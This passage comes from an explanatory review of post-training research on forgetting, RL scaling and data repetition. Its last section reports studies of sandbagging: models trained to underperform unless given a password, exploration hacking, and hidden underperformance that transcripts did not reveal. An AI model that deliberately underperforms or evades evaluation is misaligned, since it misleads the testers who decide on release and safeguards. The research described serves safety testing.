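| Context distillation on 25 generated questions | 75% | almost 8 minutes |
| Context distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds |

The last method shows roughly how much an adapter of this size can hold, but is unrealistic because developers do not know users' questions in advance. Charakorn and colleagues also expect that ordinary distillation would outperform Doc-to-LoRA if it used hundreds or thousands of generated questions. This is supported by the earlier experiments with rewritten Wikipedia passages, in which extensive training matched the prompt.

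### Repeated solutions and later training

Gains stored in the weights do not need a prompt, but further training can remove them. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in how well their gains survive it. Sheikh (2026) showed this in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of a set of 221 MATH-500 problems when made to reason. Sheikh trained LoRA adapters on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, so the training taught no new mathematics. Instead, it raised the share of answers in which the model reasoned without being told to from 39% to 100%.

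Each adapter trained on 4,480 examples in total, but the examples differed:

- The *drilled* model saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- The *once-trained* model saw 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each.
- The *fresh-solution* model saw the same 579 problems as the drilled model and just as often, but with a new solution each time.

Sheikh then continued training the same adapters on data unrelated to mathematics. One version of this later stage was a single pass over 8,544 everyday instructions at the original learning rate. Two stress tests used only 20 updates but three times the learning rate, one on the same kind of instructions and one on puzzles whose answers contained no reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the models were made to reason before answering:

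| Model | Before later training | After one pass over instructions | After the instruction stress test | After the puzzle stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The fresh-solution model was trained on just as few problems as the drilled one, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. The effect also appeared in two further training runs, a 35B model, a model from another family and an arithmetic game, but its size varied a great deal. In the instruction stress test, the drilled 9B model lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained one, depending on the run and the choice of problems.

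The number of training passes also mattered. After about three passes over the solutions, the 9B model lost no more than about three points in either stress test. After five, it lost 9.5 points in the instruction test. The s1 project used five passes over its thousand examples, and LIMO used 15. However, both projects trained all of a model's weights rather than just an adapter, so the 9B model's results do not show that their models are equally fragile.

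### Why a new adapter helps

Many users receive a model whose adapter has already been merged into the weights and train a new adapter on top. When Sheikh did this, the drilled model lost nothing after the training pass over everyday instructions, scoring 96.2%. In the instruction stress test, it still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained model, so the new adapter reduced the problem but did not remove it.

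The structure of an adapter may explain part of this. A small update changes its product B·A by about

```
B · ΔA  +  ΔB · A
```

The larger B already is, the more a given change to A moves the weights. Repeating the solutions had made B about twice as large in the drilled model as in the once-trained model, and the drilled model's weights moved about 1.6 times as far in later training. A new adapter starts with B at zero, so the same training moves every model's weights by a similar amount. This explanation fits the measurements, but Sheikh did not test it directly, and it does not explain why the drilled model was still more fragile with a new adapter.

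KL divergence from the base model helped to predict forgetting in earlier experiments but was a poor predictor here. Sheikh trained another model on solutions sampled at a low temperature. This training moved the model's output probabilities three quarters as far as drilling had, but the model lost almost nothing in the stress tests.

Developers can reduce the damage by mixing some of the original solutions into the later training, which is called replay. In a gentler stage with 1,920 instructions, replacing 6.25% of each batch with original solutions cut the drilled model's extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1. In the instruction stress test, the model's accuracy was 91.5% with replay and 59.3% without it. Replay was less effective in the puzzle test, where accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 22.5% without it.

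### Early exposure to the target data

Protection can also begin much earlier in training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), Feng, Ghosal and colleagues trained small models in three stages. In one experiment, they trained a 135M-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of general web text, then on texts about music, and finally on texts about chemistry. They varied how much of the music data they also mixed into the first stage, from none to one full pass.

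After the music stage, when a developer would normally test them, all the models predicted new music texts about equally well. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music during pretraining predicted music texts better than the others did, because the early exposure had made the skill more durable.

Those models had also seen more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music text only once. Keeping all the music data for the music stage gave the best result right after that stage. Moving some of it into pretraining gave a worse result at that point but the best result after the chemistry stage.

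The researchers explain this with a simplified two-layer network. If pretraining includes no music, the network has no separate features for music, and the later music stage can only modify features that other subjects also use. Training on chemistry then overwrites those changes. Including some music in pretraining creates features specific to music. Chemistry texts do not activate these features, so training on chemistry does not alter them.

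Early exposure also helped when the target skill was following instructions, and similar patterns appeared in a 1B model. Mixing general text into the second stage helped further, though for the 1B model this did more to preserve general ability than to preserve the target skill. The study measured how well the models predicted text, because models this small do little better than chance on most tests. It is unclear whether the instructions in Olmo 3's mid-training data make its skills more durable in the same way.

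### Training several skills in sequence

Developers often train an agent on one skill after another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, did this with Qwen3-8B-Base, using reinforcement learning in all four stages. For searching and customer service in online shops, they first fine-tuned the model on successful attempts. The table shows scores after each stage, in percent:

| After training on | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (Natural Questions) | Online shop (τ³-Bench retail) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
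|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Online shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Following instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Training on mathematics improved search, and training on search did little harm to mathematics. The online shop stage then removed almost everything the model had gained in both. The last stage brought some of it back. Wang and colleagues tested only this order, so another might produce different losses.

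Wang and colleagues tried to restore the search skill by on-policy distillation, using the model saved after the search stage as the teacher. This raised the search score from 14.6% to 48.4%, slightly above the teacher's score. They write that the model largely kept its skill in online shops, but its retail score fell from 34.0% to 15.8%.

The balance between skills improved when the saved model from each of the four stages was used as the teacher for its own task. Applied to the final model, this method raised the mathematics score to 21.3% and the search score to 45.2%, while the retail score fell only from 29.6% to 27.7%. The researchers also trained a separate adapter for each skill and added a program that chooses among them. This scored 21.0% on mathematics, 49.7% on search, 32.9% on retail and 85.0% on following instructions. Separate adapters prevent reinforcement learning on one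 skill from overwriting another, but the system needs a reliable way to choose the right adapter.

### Suppressed or erased

When a model's score falls after later training, the skill may be gone from the weights (*erasure*), or the model may still have it but no longer use it (*suppression*). An ordinary test cannot show which has happened.

A first check is to make the model reason before it answers. After the instruction stress test, none of the 9B models Sheikh examined reasoned unprompted. The drilled and once-trained models were 9.7 points apart when they answered freely and 35.4 points apart when made to reason, so the drilled model had lost more than the habit of starting to reason.

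Adding "Wait" to make the model continue whenever it stopped too early recovered 41% of its extra loss after the instruction test and 6.5% after the puzzle test. These results alone would suggest that most of the missing ability had been erased.

The best evidence comes from how quickly the skill returns with a little training. Five updates on correct mathematical solutions closed 98% of the gap between the drilled and once-trained models after the instruction test. The same updates barely changed the once-trained model, so they were restoring an ability rather than adding one. To rule out that the model had relearned the mathematics, Sheikh also used examples of reasoning about everyday requests that contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these examples closed 98% of the gap after the instruction test and 97% after the puzzle test. The drilled model had therefore kept its mathematical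 ability, but later training had suppressed the way of reasoning that used it.

This result applies to a skill that the base model already had. Sheikh also taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which the base model got right only 0.2% of the time. The drilled model then solved 37.9% of new problems, compared with 66.3% for the once-trained model. Every model lost the skill after the instruction stress test.

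The answer is less certain in the agent experiment. The search score rose from 14.6% to 33.5% during the instruction stage, which contained no search training. A suppressed skill may have returned, but most of the recovery could be a general effect of learning to follow instructions, because the base model's search score also rose, from 13.3% to 26.4%, when Wang and colleagues trained it only on following instructions. The mathematics results are better evidence of suppression. Instruction training alone lowered the base model's AIME score from 6.5% to zero, but in the sequence it raised the score from 6.0% to 10.2%, so some of the earlier mathematical training had probably survived.

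## When do the gains from more training level off?

Each additional hour of training eventually adds less to a model's score. Long runs are expensive, so researchers try to predict the final score from the first part of a run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this problem for reinforcement learning. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

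### An S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning

They describe a model's score during training with the formula

```
R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)
```

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, and the score, R(C), is the average share of correct attempts at problems kept out of the training data. R0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never reaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

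Suppose R0 is 0.30, A is 0.60, B is 1 and Cmid is 1,000 GPU-hours. The score is then 0.45 after 1,000 hours, about 0.57 after 10,000 and about 0.60 after 100,000. The first 10,000 hours add about 0.27 to the score, and the next 90,000 add only about 0.02. If B were 2, the model would reach about 0.60 after 10,000 hours instead of 100,000, but the ceiling would be the same.

A method with a higher ceiling can look worse at first. The table compares this example with a second method that has a ceiling of 0.65 but needs 5,000 hours to make half of its gain:

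| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The second method moves ahead only after 23,000 hours, so a developer who compared scores at 10,000 hours would choose the worse method for a long training run.

### How well early results predicted later ones

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8B model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. They fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 0.645. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off near 0.65. A forecast for Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion of its weights for each token, also held when extended from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

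These forecasts were easier than they may sound because, according to the fitted curve, the 8B model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours. The choice of formula still mattered. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same results, or 0.74 when the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 in both cases.

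### Which choices raised the ceiling

The table shows the fitted values for some of the longer runs:

| Run | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half of the gain (Cmid) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 8B model, answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 8B model, batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

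Three repeated runs with the standard settings had performance ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise. Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling by more than 0.02 but slowed early progress. Scout needed only a sixth of the compute to surpass the 8B model's performance.

In shorter tests, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight updates, also raised it considerably. Letting the model write new answers while training continued on earlier ones mainly saved time.

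The researchers then combined the best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings were nearly the same, and most changes affected only the speed. Even numerical precision made little difference to the 8B model, although it still helped Scout. A choice can therefore raise one recipe's ceiling but not another's, perhaps because several of the improvements prevent the same kind of instability. The ceilings from the shorter tests are less certain, because some of those runs became unstable after about 3,500 hours.

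All these ceilings are for accuracy with one attempt, so they don't show whether coverage has stopped growing. They were also measured on problems like those in training. With small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving early while the score on the held-out problems kept rising.

### Why a straight line fits equally well at first

Several studies from 2026 use a simpler, *log-linear* law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

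```
R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)
```

R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain per tenfold increase. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is close to a straight line. In the first example above, the line that touches the S-shaped curve at 1,000 hours has a b of about 0.17:

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
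| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

From 300 to 3,000 hours, the two differ by less than a point, which noise in the test scores could easily hide. At 100,000 hours they are 20 points apart, and after about 1.5 million hours the log-linear law predicts a score above 100%.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws, the straight line and the S-shaped curve, to the first 200 steps of their runs with Qwen3-14B, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included coding problems flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted. Doubling the compute is a short extension on this scale, so the mathematics run may not have reached the point where it flattens. The forecasts were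 less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics tests.

The choice of score can also create a plateau, since a percentage can't rise above 100. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play video games and rated them on the Elo scale, which has no upper limit. The ratings rose log-linearly with compute and were much easier to predict than the average game score.

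### How pretraining affects later reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues started their 8B runs from a single model, so they could not test how the ceiling depends on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used GRPO to train them on chess puzzles. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20M to 680M weights, and summarised the results as

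```
R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)
```

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts moves in new games. N is the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score at the reference amount of compute, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at the smallest amount of compute and −0.99 at the largest, so more reinforcement learning did not make up for weak pretraining. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. Only the 20M models trained long enough for a ceiling to be estimated. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 across ten runs, and pretraining loss explained 90% of that variation.

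The pattern was similar in a 1-billion-parameter language model that Shen and colleagues pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and then trained on mathematics problems.

### Dividing compute between the stages

If pretraining improves the results of reinforcement learning, a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between the two. In the chess experiments, pretraining was the better use of a small budget, and the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the total, from 5% to 32% for the 20M model. When Shen and colleagues also used their formula to choose the model size, the best share was about 20% at the budget for which a 50M model was best and 28% at the budget for which a 680M model was best.

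These percentages are rough because the predicted score changes little near the best split. The formula was also less accurate for larger models. When the researchers left out all the 680M runs and predicted them from the others, the typical error was 0.048, about three times as large as for the smaller sizes.

There is little reason to expect the same split for large language models, because the loss in chess fell much faster with additional pretraining data than it does for ordinary text. For comparison, Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, although developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning.

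The best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on how many attempts a user can make. For the larger chess models, reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and more pretraining often improved it more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made the model play some correct moves often that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also made the model more likely to play wrong moves it already preferred.

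### More examples or more passes in supervised fine-tuning

A developer can extend supervised fine-tuning by adding examples or by repeating the ones already collected. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the two with the number of weight updates fixed at 51,200, one example per update. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, in percent:

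| Examples and passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 examples, once | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 6,400 examples, 8 times | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 1,600 examples, 32 times | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 400 examples, 128 times | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

The gains stopped at about the point where a model had memorised its training examples and could predict almost every token in them. The 4B model reached that point sooner and then got worse. Part of the improvement came from models finishing more of their answers within the 30,000-token limit. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one pass and 89% after 32.

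New examples still helped when they came from a good teacher model. With 16 passes over solutions written by Qwen3-8B, increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 raised Olmo3-7B's accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy barely changed, from 20.6% to 20.8%.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for more ordinary tasks, such as extracting information from text. In two 8B models, training on new examples lowered the loss on held-out data, but making more than about two passes over the same data raised it. Much of the disagreement may come from the measure used, since held-out loss also rose with repetition in the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, even as the models solved more problems.

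Repetition has drawbacks that these accuracy figures don't measure. In one case from the study of ordinary tasks, Qwen3-8B's score for following instructions fell from 0.78 before training to 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight. In the earlier experiments that added further training, heavy repetition also made skills easier to lose.

Repeating problems can work in reinforcement learning too, where the model writes new answers each time. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B parameters and found that when problems were scarce, the total amount of training mattered more than the number of distinct problems. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but this advantage shrank as size increased.

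### Reports from larger models

Two companies reported that reinforcement learning kept improving much larger models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes log-linear gains over thousands of steps in a model with about a trillion weights, 35 billion of them active for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear growth in both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems, and smooth gains on unseen tasks. The rise in pass@16 on the training problems is encouraging, but it doesn't show that coverage grew on new ones.

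Microsoft changed the training setup during its long climb, raising the limit on answer length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and moving to newer base models as they became available. When a run collapsed, the team fine-tuned a base model on reasoning records from earlier in the climb and continued training from there. About a million records were enough to match the earlier model, and using far more left less variety for reinforcement learning. In the smaller experiments, longer answers and better pretraining both raised the level at which performance stopped improving. The straight line may therefore join several curves, each of which would have flattened on its own.

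### Ceilings, saturated tests and exhausted problems

A model can keep improving after its benchmark score levels off if the benchmark is *saturated*, meaning that scores are already too close to the maximum to show much further progress. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, which left little room for a higher score, but only 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. In the chess experiments, the strongest models soon had little left to gain on the easiest puzzles, so Shen and colleagues measured the speed of improvement on harder ones.

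Training can also run out of useful problems, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is correct. With 16 answers per problem, this happens 19% of the time for a problem the model solves in 90% of attempts, and 85% of the time for one it solves in 99%. Khatri and colleagues stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which raised the estimated ceiling in their shorter tests. Microsoft AI had a collection of more than five million problems and trained only on those the current model solved in 10% to 80% of attempts.

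If the test still has room for higher scores and the training problems still produce both right and wrong answers, a plateau is more likely to be a real limit of the model and the training method. Even then, the fitted ceiling applies only to one model and one set of problems. The 8B model trained repeatedly on the same set of about 52,000 problems over 100,000 GPU-hours, and Khatri and colleagues did not test whether new problems would have taken it past 0.65.

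## What can prompting and fine-tuning reveal about abilities a model does not show?

A score that has levelled off under one method can still rise under another, which complicates safety testing. Developers test whether a new model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. The results help them decide whether to release the model and which safeguards it needs. Testers often only prompt the model, so they underestimate the danger if a little fine-tuning would raise the score a lot.

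The gap between what a model shows and what it can do matters most when users can download the weights, because they can then fine-tune the model themselves. It also matters if a model performs worse in tests than in normal use. Researchers call this *sandbagging* when the model does it deliberately. Nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model, so researchers study the gap in models whose abilities they have hidden on purpose.

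### Models locked with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models with about 7B weights to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model, usually the 1B model Pythia, when the password was missing or wrong. They then tried to restore the stronger performance without the password. The score with the password showed how much there was to restore.

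Fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance in programming, competition mathematics and explaining errors in code, where 512 examples worked little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest it took more because a single-letter answer gives the model less information than a full written solution and is easier to memorise.

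The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the example answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama but often scored far below its own score with the password, however many examples it saw. This is a problem for testers whose only examples come from people or models worse at the task than the model they are testing.

Training on one kind of problem often restored performance on others. Examples from one area of mathematics unlocked the rest, and a model locked on both mathematics and programming improved at both after training on either. Performance usually recovered across areas even when each had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject. The models may have learned one general rule for when to answer well or poorly, which would be easier to undo than a separate rule for each subject.

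A tester who has no good examples can still use reinforcement learning if a program or person can recognise correct answers. Reinforcement learning restored most of the locked models' ability in programming and in explaining code errors. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems. Models locked to produce random tokens did not recover. Fine-tuning first on a few mediocre answers often made reinforcement learning faster and more successful.

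These locked abilities may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. For most tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the strong model to do the task well and then hid the skill, which probably left it easy to recover. In a test with 18M-parameter models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the ability as those locked by later fine-tuning.

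### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared more ways of restoring a hidden ability. They also made some models harder to unlock through *circuit-breaking*, a form of training that shifts the model's internal numbers away from their usual values. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could restore the ability of both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but *steering*, which changes the internal numbers while the model runs, failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning restored the ability of the circuit-broken model. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it, and their results suggest that combining techniques works even better.

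The failure of steering partly reflects the form they used. Steering usually adds a fixed amount to the internal numbers. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set them to a particular value instead:

```
h  →  h − (h · v) v + t* v
```

Here h is the list of internal numbers in one layer, v is the direction in which the locked and unlocked states differ, and t* is the model's position along that direction when unlocked. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked, and the ability returned abruptly about 61% of the way from the locked position to the unlocked one. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of that distance and recovered 26% of the lost accuracy.

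Setting the unlocked value in a few layers recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy in eleven password-locked models with 1.5B to 32B parameters, about as much as fine-tuning did. The method also worked on two of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but it recovered only 44% of the lost accuracy in a third and failed on a circuit-broken model.

The method needs recordings of the model in both its locked and unlocked states, but a tester who can unlock the model at will doesn't need the method. It is more useful when a model answers honestly on some topics, because a direction found with school science questions also restored hidden knowledge about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. However, the direction differed depending on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made the model underperform.

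### When a score is an upper bound

Passing a test shows that a model can do at least that well. A developer needs further assumptions to conclude that it can do no better. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out these assumptions for prompting and for fine-tuning.

When developers test a model by prompting it, they usually use a *helpful-only* version, trained not to refuse requests. The argument is that this training removes any habit of underperforming that also appears on the training tasks, such as reluctance to help with anything dangerous. It may not remove sandbagging on a few important tasks, so the developer must show separately that this is unlikely. The evidence could be that the model cannot work out how to sandbag selectively, or that its scores fit the trend from smaller models.

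The essay's judgment that current models are barely capable of such reasoning may be out of date. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that leading models already have many of the skills this reasoning would require. They also trained two locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B to stop refusing harmful requests, but this restored none of the models' hidden ability.

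Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself needs different assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A model that underperforms on the test also underperforms on the training tasks | It underperforms only on tasks missing from the training data, or only when continuing its own text |
| Underperforming earns a worse score in training | People cannot demonstrate or recognise the best work the model can do |
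| Training removes behaviour that earns a worse score | There are too few examples, the behaviour is too rare to affect the average, or the model never tries a better approach |

Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test set, training may never correct the underperformance. Taylor and colleagues saw this happen with one of their two locked models. It underperformed only on computer security challenges, and training on other tasks did not restore its performance. The other model underperformed on many tasks, and training on a single science answer raised its score on the security challenges by 17 points.

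The experiment with examples from Llama 7B shows how the second assumption can fail. Even expert demonstrations may be a poor guide if a model works best in ways that differ from how people work. In an example from Redwood Research, AI agents working on a set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that imitated the experts might do worse.

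Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics experiment shows how reinforcement learning can fail, since it needs some successes to reward. A model could in theory exploit this by deliberately avoiding good approaches during training, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Redwood Research thinks people could often prevent it by suggesting approaches and checking that the model follows them.

All of this concerns a fixed model in fixed conditions. Once a company releases the weights, anyone can apply better training methods as they appear, and no team of testers can try everything the whole research community might. Experiments with locked models are also limited, because they can only show whether a method restores an ability that researchers already know how to bring out.

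### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Testers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model already had an ability that fine-tuning taught it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that testers cannot tell from the training method alone whether fine-tuning taught the ability or revealed it.

Taylor and colleagues ran into this problem in a blind test, in which one team had to identify which models another team had locked. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer fully restored the hidden abilities of both locked models. But it also improved some ordinary models, including one that gained 10 points on a graduate-level science test. The first team judged only two of the five models correctly, up from one before it could use training.

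The size of a gain was also misleading. On the security challenges, one example raised a locked model's score by about 36 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The other 23 points may reflect something the model learned from the example, such as how to use the tools, or an ability that the password did not unlock. The team also kept the version with the highest test score from each training run, which makes the gains look larger. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one example because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves they had seen.

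The amount of training a model needs is therefore useful evidence of whether it already had an ability, but not proof. As Donoway and colleagues note, a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can get the same score before training, but the way their scores rise during training can help distinguish them. If a model already has an ability, one example may be enough to show it what the tester wants. A model that can add could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example shows it which kind of answer to give.

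Learning a new subject should look different, because the model has to see many separate facts or skills before it does well on all of them. If a task draws on 50 facts, each equally likely to appear in an example, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. Until it has covered most of the subject, each new example can improve its performance more than the last. This fits the earlier finding that bringing out an existing ability takes far less information than teaching a new one.

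Learning the answer format also produces a quick early gain, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the answer itself. Testing on problems that were not used in training helps to rule out memorised answers like those in noughts and crosses. Training on examples from another subject is better still, because they cannot supply the missing knowledge. Examples of reasoning about everyday requests, for instance, restored the mathematical skill that later training had suppressed in an earlier experiment.

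If a model's weights are public, whether fine-tuning reveals a dangerous ability or teaches it may matter less than how much fine-tuning is needed. If ten examples are enough to make the model dangerous, anyone can supply them. The distinction matters more when users can only prompt the model, because they might find a prompt that brings out an ability it already has, but they can't add one that requires fine-tuning.

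### Fine-tuned versions in developers' tests

When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested what an attacker could turn the model into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that tests of open models should cover the changes a malicious user could realistically make, including fine-tuning. For this test, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used reinforcement learning to make one version of the model as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

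The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one set of long questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the estimate for human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Cybersecurity scores barely changed. The small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, which its earlier training was already meant to correct.

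OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. This conclusion depends on how thorough the training was. Wallace and colleagues say they may have missed the model's full potential because they used limited training data and simple tools. They also did not restore the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. According to the model card, the cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds. Outside reviewers had recommended having the model choose the best of several attempts in every test, but OpenAI did this only in some because it expected little further gain.

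Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's system card (Anthropic, 2026), as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, another Claude model checked 1,000 transcripts from Anthropic's tests of dangerous capabilities, including some from a helpful-only version. It looked for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that Opus 4.6 had considered making such mistakes.

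Reading a model's transcripts can reveal only what appears in the text. In the blind test by Taylor and colleagues, people and automated tools found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of one of the locked models. But that model had been trained directly to underperform, so it did not need to reason about when to do so. A model that had to work out when to underperform might leave more evidence.
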